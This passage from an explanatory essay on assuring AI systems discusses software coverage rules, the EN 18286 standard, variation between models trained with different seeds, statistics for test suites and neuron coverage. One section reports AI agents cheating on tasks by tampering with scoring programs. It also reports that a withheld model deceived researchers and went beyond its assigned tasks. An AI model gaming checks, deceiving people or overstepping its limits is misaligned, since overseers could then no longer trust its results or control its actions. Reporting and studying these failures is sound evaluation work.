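| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
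| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

If the rule's only instruction is to apply the brake, test 1 executes every statement, which satisfies Level C. Adding test 2 produces both outcomes of the decision, as Level B requires. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the pedestrian, tests 1 and 3 for the car's motion, and tests 3 and 4 for the pedal. This takes four tests here, although the three conditions have eight possible combinations.

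These tests can reveal mistakes. If a programmer had typed OR in place of AND, test 1 would still pass, but in test 2 a moving car would brake for no reason. Engineers also use coverage to check the tests. They first derive tests from the requirements and then look for code that those tests never reached. Such code may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does not belong in the program.

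The code of the network that detects the pedestrian repeats a few operations in layer after layer. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, and replaces negative sums with zero. Processing a single photograph runs all of these statements. If the programmer wrote the last operation as a decision ("if the sum is negative"), the same photograph will almost certainly produce both outcomes, because some of the many sums will be negative and others positive. The decision has only one condition, so Level A requires nothing more. Testing the program's final step may require a second photograph, because that step compares the network's score with a threshold and reports either a pedestrian or none.

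Two photographs can thus bring the network's code to full coverage at the strictest level. The tester would learn how the model handles those two photographs and almost nothing about the millions of others it will process. A network with random weights, which cannot recognise anybody, would reach full coverage about as easily. The coverage rule works for the controller because a programmer wrote its behaviour as decisions in the code. The network's behaviour varies with its weights, which the rule does not examine.

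DO-178C also has rules for data files that influence how a program behaves, and in principle a network's weights could count as such data. Under those rules, engineers verify that each value is correct. That is feasible for a table of engine limits, but nobody can say what the correct value of an individual weight would be. The EU's aviation safety agency has therefore proposed separate objectives for trained components, called "learning assurance".

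Much of the discipline of software standards remains useful for AI. Engineers can review a training program line by line and test its parts, which may reveal a bug they had missed because the model's test score was respectable. Strict version control can prevent a factory from installing the wrong weights. But none of this shows how often a correctly trained model will make errors, so the team still has to test the model.

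### What practitioners did in 2024

Process standards also depend on companies being able to meet their requirements. In *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded how practitioners approached AI quality assurance before EN 18286 existed. They interviewed 15 people at 15 organisations in Singapore, China, the United States and Canada, for 45 to 70 minutes each, then tested their conclusions in a survey of 50 other practitioners.

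The interviewees discussed eleven properties that quality assurance might cover. They considered correctness the most important, followed by "model relevance" (how well a model's capabilities suit the data it will meet), efficiency, and ease of deployment. They paid comparatively little attention to security and fairness. The AI Act has requirements on cybersecurity and bias in data, so a quality system based on the Act would direct effort towards subjects these practitioners tended to neglect. This is a point in favour of process standards, since a company left to its own priorities may not check everything that matters to other people.

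Efficiency was hard to achieve because speed, cost and accuracy trade off against one another. A larger model might recognise more pedestrians but take so long that the car brakes too late. The study reports model compression as one remedy, but compression produces a new model, which the manufacturer would have to test again.

Wang and colleagues also recommended 21 practices covering the stages of AI development. In the survey, only ten of them had clear support from practitioners, with an average rating above 4, the score for agreement. Another eight averaged above 3.5. The ratings measure practitioners' support for the practices but not whether the practices reduce failures, so they don't provide the missing evidence that disciplined development produces better models.

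The study is small, and its interviewees came through personal contacts, events and referrals. None of them worked in Europe, and only one worked for a small organisation. The interviews also took place before AI agents took over much of the coding.

In the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lawmakers state that complying with the AI Act had proved more burdensome than expected, which they attribute to delays in standards and national oversight. This suggests that part of the burden came from uncertainty about what to do, which a finished standard should reduce. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, similarly argues that the draft of EN 18286 turns Article 17 into concrete controls that organisations can implement and audit.

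### Objections and replies

Critics of process standards often complain of paper compliance, where a company produces the right documents without making a better product. The draft of EN 18286 is open to this complaint because it requires enough records "to have confidence that the processes have been carried out as planned", which a company can produce even if its plan is poor. The risk is greater when the company also assesses itself.

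Records can still expose some kinds of cheating. Suppose the brake misses 1 pedestrian in 700 and the manufacturer then relaxes its limit to 1 in 500. If the test plan has a date and a version history, an auditor can see that the limit changed after the test. Without such records, the auditor would see only a limit and a result that met it. Records protect against this only if someone checks them, so it matters whether the assessment is independent.

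A more serious objection is that the standard sets no level of performance. Leaving it out is reasonable because the standard applies to all sectors, and no single error rate could suit both a hiring tool and a medical device. If no law, sector standard or customer sets a level, though, the provider chooses its own and judges whether it has met it. The provider's risk management should restrain it from choosing an absurd limit, but many limits that favour the provider would look reasonable, as the manufacturer's single overall limit for the brake did until someone worked out the miss rate for rainy nights.

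Others object to how the standards are written. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The group cited a 2016 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that the people who write them should therefore work as openly as other lawmakers.

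The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based", and that it doesn't control the technical content. As safeguards, it pointed out that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, that about a dozen reviewed the drafts in February 2025, and that it assesses each standard before citing it. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard afterwards. But Commission staff had told the group, in answer to an earlier request, that they held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

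The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, the office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. The outcome supports part of the complaint but does not establish that companies captured the process.

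Some evidence also points to wider participation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Adam Leon Smith counts 17 partner or liaison organisations on the committee, including the European Trade Union Confederation. But a seat on the committee does not guarantee influence over the text. While the experts' affiliations remain unpublished, outsiders cannot properly judge the committee's balance, and the decision to let providers choose their own limits will look suspicious even if it had sound technical reasons.

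The best replies to these objections concern traceability and accountability, which testing a model cannot provide. A company can lack both even if its model is excellent on the day of release. If an accident reveals that the brake fails when its lens is wet, the manufacturer has to find every car with the same weights and learn whether other products share the fault. Good records help with this in a way that a test score cannot. A named person with a budget also has to be responsible for acting on the warning.

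Process assurance also has a cost advantage. The draft of EN 18286 says that the documentation of a quality management system should be common to all the AI systems it covers, so a manufacturer can reuse it when adding a second product, although each system still needs its own technical documentation and tests. An auditor who finds that engineers never review training code has found a weakness that could affect every model the company makes, probably more cheaply than by testing them all. But a favourable finding can count as evidence about the next model only to the extent that the process reliably produces models that behave alike.

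## Why the same data and code can produce different models

An auditor who approves a manufacturer's data and working methods has in effect approved a training recipe, meaning the dataset, code and settings used to produce a model. The main argument against stopping there is that one recipe can produce many models that differ in the property that matters. Showing that the recipe meets the standards therefore doesn't establish that any particular model, including the one in the car, has that property.

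This argument's practical importance depends on how much the models differ. If every model the recipe could produce were safe enough, it would hardly matter which one the manufacturer installed.

### How one recipe allows many models

A training program starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order. The starting weights and the order depend on the seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Two runs with the same data and code but different seeds end with different weights.

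Training data often don't determine how the finished model behaves. A recipe, meaning the data and code used to train a model, is underspecified when it can produce many models that score alike on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. The model's two unknowns are β, the number of people an infectious person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data are enough to estimate this difference but not β and D separately.

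For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so the two versions fit the first weeks equally well. But an infectious person infects R = β × D others in total, which is 2.5 in the first version and 4 in the second. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, so the first version predicts 23% and the second 40%. More data from the same early weeks would hardly help to choose between them.

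The brake can have the same problem. Suppose the manufacturer has corrected its dataset so that night rain makes up 2% of the test images, as it does on the road. It then trains two models that differ only in their random seeds. Model A misses 1% of pedestrians in night rain and 0.05% in other conditions. Model B misses 3% in night rain and 0.01% in other conditions.

| Per 100,000 encounters | Model A | Model B |
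|---|---|---|
| Misses in night rain (2,000 encounters) | 20 | 60 |
| Misses in other conditions (98,000 encounters) | 49 | about 10 |
| All misses | 69 | about 70 |
| Misses the requirement permits | 100 | 100 |

Both models pass with almost the same score, although B misses three times as many pedestrians on rainy nights. If the manufacturer also limited misses on rainy nights to 2%, only A would meet that limit. The dataset and process records are identical for both models, so the manufacturer can tell them apart only by scoring the rainy nights separately for each trained model.

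With underspecification, some training runs turn out well and others badly. By contrast, a gap in the data, like the shortage of rainy nights described earlier, tends to harm every model trained on that data, so an inspector can look for it in advance.

A standard could require the manufacturer to fix and record the seed, which would make a training run easier to reproduce. This would not ensure a good model, because nobody can tell whether a seed is good without testing the model it produces. It also would not keep the next model close to the last one if anything else changed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment on language models with 300 million weights, with five runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. The loss measures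 how badly a model predicts text. Five runs are too few to rank the sources of randomness, but either one alone produced most of the spread.

### The experiments of 2020

The best-known evidence that such differences matter comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who six years ago trained groups of models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the models on ordinary test data and on stress tests, each of which checks a particular requirement, such as handling poor image quality.

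One group consisted of 50 models built to ResNet-50, a standard design for classifying photographs. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. On another stress test, ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, the standard deviation was only about 0.2 points.

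The problem persisted with a stronger model. The team made 30 fine-tuned versions of BiT, a larger image model already trained on a huge collection of photographs. These models averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, again with a spread of about 0.1 points, but on low-contrast images the spread was 1.9 points.

Researchers used the same data and code to train ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models performed similarly on ordinary test images but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. This could matter in practice, because a clinic may well buy a new camera. Ten models for classifying skin conditions also performed similarly overall, but varied more when the researchers scored them on each skin type separately. The skin results are weaker evidence, because scores vary more in small groups of images anyway.

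For language, the team used five versions of BERT, an early language model, each pretrained (trained on general text) with a different seed. They fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, giving 100 models per task. One stress test checked whether a model relied on gender stereotypes, for instance by rating a sentence about a nurse as closer in meaning to one about a woman than to one about a man. The models differed in how much they relied on stereotypes, and their ordinary scores did not predict this well. The pretraining run also had a systematic effect, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may inherit variation that it cannot explain from its own records.

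These results show that models trained with the same data and code can perform equally well on an ordinary test but differently on a relevant one. They don't show how often the difference is large enough to make one model acceptable and another unacceptable, and the systems tested are far smaller than today's language models.

### Language models since 2025

Newer work on language models finds more agreement between runs than the 2020 experiments might suggest. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training mostly followed a consistent course across seeds, although some runs were outliers.

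*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) measures how much grammatical accuracy varies between seeds. The test presents pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, and counts how often a model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, so the study converts accuracy to a scale on which chance is close to 0 and a perfect score is 1, then takes the gap between the best and worst of three seeds. Across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration, the median gap was 0.020, or about one percentage point of accuracy for models well above chance. In a tenth of the combinations, the gap was at least 0.160, or about eight points. The seed therefore hardly matters for most of these grammatical skills, but an auditor who saw only the median would miss the exceptions.

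Disagreement seems to concentrate where training examples are scarce. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that differently seeded models assign to the next token. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that two models give to token x, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the models agree completely. Models first became more alike during training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones. If image models behave similarly, the seed would matter most in conditions like night rain, which make up a small part of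 the data, but this study doesn't test that.

Size may therefore weaken the argument from underspecification for the largest models, at least for common inputs, but it is less reassuring for unfamiliar tasks. In *Find Central Dogma Again* (2025), GPT-2-type models pretrained with different seeds scored within 1% of one another on English and French. After fine-tuning with different seeds, the models' best and worst accuracies at matching DNA to protein sequences differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most did only slightly better than guessing, while a few did well. This is an extreme change of task, but checking only the data and code would miss such differences between models.

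Variation between training runs also affects how to read a published score, because the margin of error beside a benchmark result normally reflects only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned a model repeatedly with the same data and settings, always taking the model's most probable answer to avoid adding randomness at that stage. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual margin. The project had previously treated differences between training recipes as real effects even when they were smaller than this variation.

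### Different models from one company

Recent commercial models offer less direct evidence. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times.

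Google's models cheated at widely different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating in 8.0% of runs for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out six days earlier. Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for the two OpenAI models that the tracker dates to 17 November were much closer, at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

These figures are weaker evidence than the seed experiments, because the models also differ in size and training data, and Google may have changed its methods between them. Better data rules might have prevented some of the cheating. But a customer choosing between the Gemini models could not learn from a quality management certificate, such as one based on EN 18286, that one model cheats almost eight times as often as another.

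OpenAI's experience in autumn 2026 supports the same conclusion. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. It had done badly in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

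A defender of process standards could fairly count this as a success. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, and a rule requiring such a check is a process rule. But following that rule means examining the particular model. If OpenAI had relied on GPT-6 Astra's results and the similarity of its methods, it would have had no reason to stop GPT-6.1. The case shows that a company's process does not determine its models' behaviour. As with Google, however, the models differ in more than their seeds, so the case provides little evidence of how much chance contributed.

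### Assuring the recipe statistically

If the same data and code can produce different models, a standard could require the manufacturer to train several models with different seeds, stress-test them all, and show that they reliably pass. Measuring the variation this way answers much of the argument that standards for data and code are not enough.

Researchers already compare recipes in this way. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports three training runs for each of two recipes, using models with half a billion weights. On four measures, the recipes' averages differed by 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, so three runs each were enough to show that one recipe was better on average.

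Showing that a recipe almost never produces a bad model takes many more runs. As with the sample of web documents, n passes out of n give only an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, it is exactly

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a manufacturer trains three models from the same data and code and all three pass a test, the failure rate for such models could still be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). With ten passes out of ten, the limit is 26%, and the manufacturer would need 59 out of 59 to bring it below 5%. Fewer models would be enough if the manufacturer used their actual scores and assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, but the outlier runs in *PolyPythias* are a reason to distrust that assumption.

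The stress tests also have to cover the right conditions, because fifty models could pass every test and still share a weakness that the tests missed. In a passage quoted by Datanami (2020), D'Amour's team recommends developing good practices for building such tests around each application's requirements, rather than standardising on particular benchmarks. A standard could set out how the brake's manufacturer should derive its stress tests, and leave the manufacturer to include wet lenses and rainy nights. Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* reports that the team also calls good coverage of possible failures "a major challenge".

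Cost limits the method to fairly small models or short training runs. The repeated pretraining runs described above used models with at most half a billion weights. A brake manufacturer could probably afford ten or twenty runs of a compact image model. A developer whose largest model takes up much of its computing capacity for months would find it hard to justify even a second run. It could repeat the fine-tuning alone, but the BERT experiment suggests this would miss the variation that comes from pretraining.

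Even a well-tested recipe gives only a probability that the next model will work properly, which is a poor substitute for testing the brake's model itself. A factory process with a 5% defect rate produces about five faulty parts in every hundred, but every car receives a copy of the same model weights. If the recipe goes wrong in 5% of training runs, there is a 5% chance that the whole fleet has the fault. The manufacturer has to train the model before installing it, so it may as well test that model too.

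Statistical assurance is more useful to a company that trains models often, such as one that fine-tunes a separate small model for each of a thousand customers. Testing every model thoroughly might be impractical, but the company could use a measured failure rate for the recipe to estimate how many bad models to expect and decide how hard to look for them.

### What happens after an update

The same argument counts against relying on a single model-level analysis. D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress-test result as describing an individual checkpoint, or saved set of weights. If a new seed alone can change how a model behaves on rainy nights, a result for this year's brake cannot be assumed to hold for next year's, which will probably also have new training images.

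An update can improve a model's overall score and still introduce new errors. Suppose the current model misses 70 pedestrians in a test of 100,000 encounters and its successor misses 60. If only 30 of those 60 are among the original 70, the update has fixed 40 misses and introduced 30 new ones. The manufacturer would need to compare the two models encounter by encounter to find the new misses and see whether they have something in common, such as involving children or people in wheelchairs.

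The work is easiest to repeat where a computer can run the tests and judge the results. The brake's test images remain usable after an update, although they will gradually become less informative if the manufacturer keeps adjusting its models to do well on them. Work that depends on people studying one set of weights is harder to repeat. This is a pressing problem for general-purpose models because new ones are released so often. The Gray Swan tracker lists three Gemini 4 models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, each with its own report. A two-month analysis of GPT-6 Astra that began in September would have ended around the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

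Earlier results still help decide what to test. If ten previous versions of the brake all had trouble with wet lenses, testers should check the eleventh closely for the same problem. A manufacturer can also reduce testing by updating less often, or by changing the controller and leaving the model's weights alone. In the second case, the model's own test results would still apply to the same inputs, but the manufacturer would have to retest whether the car stops in time.

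## How to design a test suite and what a pass supports

The manufacturer now has a finished set of weights and needs a test suite to find out whether they can go into cars. A test suite is a chosen set of inputs with a way to judge each output. The conclusions a pass supports depend on how many inputs the suite contains, which situations they come from, and how the tester decides whether an output is correct.

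### How many encounters the brake has to pass

Suppose the brake detects the pedestrian in all n test encounters. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

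For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the limit that applied to the sample of web documents. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3%.

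The brake may miss no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, so it needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. A brake that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass such a test about one time in twenty, and a worse brake would pass less often. More generally, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a test used to approve systems as statistically sound at level δ if it accepts an unacceptable system with a probability of at most δ, which is 5% here. The probability that a brake which passed is good also depends on how often the manufacturer produces bad brakes, so it need not be 95%. Evidence about the manufacturer's process can help estimate how often that happens.

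Requiring zero misses also rejects many good brakes. One that misses only 1 in 10,000 pedestrians would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The manufacturer could instead allow three misses in about 7,750 encounters. A brake at the limit would be about as likely to pass as before, but the better brake would pass 99% of the time. The manufacturer has to fix the number of permitted misses before the test, since otherwise it could keep adding encounters until the result looked good.

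The calculation assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of those the car will meet. Only 2% of these happen on rainy nights, so a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 on rainy nights alone would take about 150,000 random encounters. Filming 3,000 encounters on rainy nights would be far cheaper. If the manufacturer settled for a miss rate below 2% on rainy nights, about 150 rainy-night encounters would be enough.

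Sampling each condition separately is called stratified sampling. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a method tried on two industrial systems, one that estimates free deck space on oil platforms and one that detects card fraud. The tester first sets a limit, such as catching at least 98% of frauds. After collecting the sample, the tester draws 1,000 new samples from it at random, with replacement, and uses the variation in their scores to calculate a confidence interval. This is called bootstrapping. The tester then divides the distance between the average score and the limit by the distance between the average and the nearer end of the interval. If the ratio is below 1, the test has not shown that the system meets the limit.

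The method suits systems that fail fairly often, but it doesn't work for a brake that had no misses in the original sample. None of the 1,000 new samples can then contain a miss either, so the interval has no width and the test seems to prove that the brake never fails. The 3/n rule avoids this mistake.

Even a sound pass holds only while conditions stay similar. Alenezi points out that an unchanged system can stop meeting its specification because the world around it has changed. For example, electric scooters might become common, and their riders might look unlike any pedestrian in the test.

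### Failure rates too low to test

Halving the acceptable miss rate doubles the number of tests needed. A manufacturer that wanted to show a miss rate below 1 in 10 million would need 30 million encounters without a miss, and would have to repeat them after every update. It could run them in a simulator, but would then have to show that the simulated pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough.

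Butler and Finelli published the classic calculation in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take about 114 years.

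They also examined two possible ways round the problem. The first is to fix each bug found and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run tests faster than real time, which helps only with slow systems. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need 1.3 years of testing, but flight-control software processes ten or more inputs a second.

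Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that scientifically justified claims about reliability are "relatively modest". Other engineers still see a point in measuring it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Because it isn't always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. These positions are compatible, since Butler and Finelli were writing about failure rates far below the brake's limit.

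### The questions in a test and the questions they stand for

Evaluators usually test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A score of 80% on 200 questions can mean that the model answers 80% of those particular questions correctly, or that it would answer about 80% of all similar questions correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the paper as NIST AI 800-3.

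The difference affects how certain a score is. A steady model might always answer the same 160 questions correctly and always fail the other 40. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and rerunning the test adds no information, but it might score higher or lower on a different set of 200 questions. The standard error for generalized accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%, and only more questions can narrow it. An erratic model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly has the same interval after one run, but ten runs of the same questions narrow it to about 78% to 82%.

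Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating these intervals for 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So when a buyer reads that one model beat another, the difference may disappear with new questions.

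The study recommends a statistical technique called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it treats the log-odds of a correct answer, log[p/(1 − p)], as the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. The technique usually gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but some table questions were much harder for them than others. The technique can also reveal oddities in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the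 models' answers.

None of these intervals applies to questions of a different kind. Benchmark writers seldom draw questions at random from the work people will give a model, so generalized accuracy applies to a population of questions that may be only theoretical. Construct validity, which is whether the questions measure the intended ability at all, is a separate issue.

### Why agents need repeated runs

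An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a database and then changing a booking. It can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set randomness to zero in the models that had a setting for it.

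Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. For example, an agent that always completes the same four tasks out of five has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 1. An agent that completes every task in four runs out of five has the same accuracy but a consistency of only 0.36.

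Users would experience these two agents very differently. A company could learn which tasks the consistent agent fails and give those tasks to a person, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out. It could not do this with the other agent, because that agent has only a 33% chance of completing any given task five times in a row.

Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models they tested, which were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The researchers used only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to their tools on each, and did not test models released since the summer.

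Five runs can reveal inconsistency but can't establish reliability. By the same calculation as for the brake, an agent that completes a task five times out of five could still fail it 45% of the time. One remedy is to combine results across tasks, assuming that their success rates follow a common pattern. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies this idea to agents, and its estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80. Such estimates describe a collection of tasks better than they describe any single task, so a company would still need many runs of a task where one failure would be very damaging.

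### Dividing up the operating domain

A random sample shows how often the brake fails but may include few unusual situations. A tester can look for faults systematically by dividing the brake's operating domain into a grid. If the manufacturer distinguishes four kinds of light, four of weather, five postures and three types of road, the grid has 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 240 combinations.

Testing every combination once is easy on a computer but expensive on a track with dummies and artificial rain. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of values, such as "night and rain" or "rain and crouching", instead. Each test covers several pairs at once. Posture and light form 20 pairs, and a test can include only one of these pairs, so the manufacturer needs at least 20 tests. If it chooses them carefully, 20 are enough.

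| Goal | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every value at least once | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 20 |
| Every combination of three values | at least 80 |
| Every full combination | 240 |
| A miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in every full combination | about 720,000 |

The shorter suites are based on the assumption that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults. If the brake fails only when someone crouches in the rain at night, a suite of 20 tests will probably miss the fault, because it covers just 20 of the 80 combinations of light, weather and posture. Even a test of the right combination might not reveal the fault, since the brake might fail for half of these pedestrians but work in that test.

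Coverage and sampling therefore support different claims. A complete grid shows that the manufacturer has tested every combination it listed, but the share of combinations passed is not a miss rate, because some combinations are far more common on the road than others. A sensible manufacturer would use the grid to find faults, fix them, and then estimate the miss rate from a fresh sample. The grid also covers only the dimensions the manufacturer chose, which here do not include whether the lens is dirty.

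### Neuron coverage

A grid describes the world outside the model. Researchers have also tried to measure how much of the model itself a test suite exercises. Code coverage is of little use for this, because two photographs can be enough to execute a network's entire code. In 2017, *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its output is a number. The tester chooses a threshold and calculates

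neuron coverage = neurons that exceed the threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons

If ten daytime photographs activate 700 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 70%. Adding a photograph that activates 50 more raises it to 75%. *DeepXplore* also describes a program that alters images step by step to activate unused neurons and make several similar networks disagree. The altered images reached 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of randomly chosen images.

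The idea appeals to testers because it gives them a number to increase, as code coverage does. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists many later variants, including one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. But tests can activate a neuron without testing every decision it contributes to. The brake's network might use largely the same neurons for a pedestrian it detects and for one it misses, so a suite could reach high coverage without including the missed pedestrian.

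Experiments have mostly supported the sceptics. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They confirmed that searching for high coverage was less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate how a network's output responds to changes in its input to find the changes most likely to cause an error. But retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven search had uncovered, so the two approaches seem to find different faults.

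Tests on language models gave a similar result. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on models ranging from BERT to LLaMA. The measures were fairly good at detecting variety in a test suite. They responded correctly to more varied inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and to a wider range of categories in 30. They were poor at detecting inputs that cause errors, which raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless random noise did. This suggests that coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. Using coverage to guide the search for errors found slightly more of them, 4.56% more according to the abstract and 3.35% more according to the introduction.

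NLC, one of the most advanced measures, has a more basic problem. Published in 2023, it uses no thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that its value can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

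Few of these critics want to abandon coverage. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can help a program generate varied tests, and they describe another approach, input domain coverage, as strongly correlated with finding faults. In that approach, a separate network learns the main ways the inputs differ, and the tester covers combinations of these features, much as in the grid of 240. Present evidence supports treating low neuron coverage as a warning that a test suite lacks variety, but not treating high coverage as a reason to approve a model.

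### Tests without an answer key

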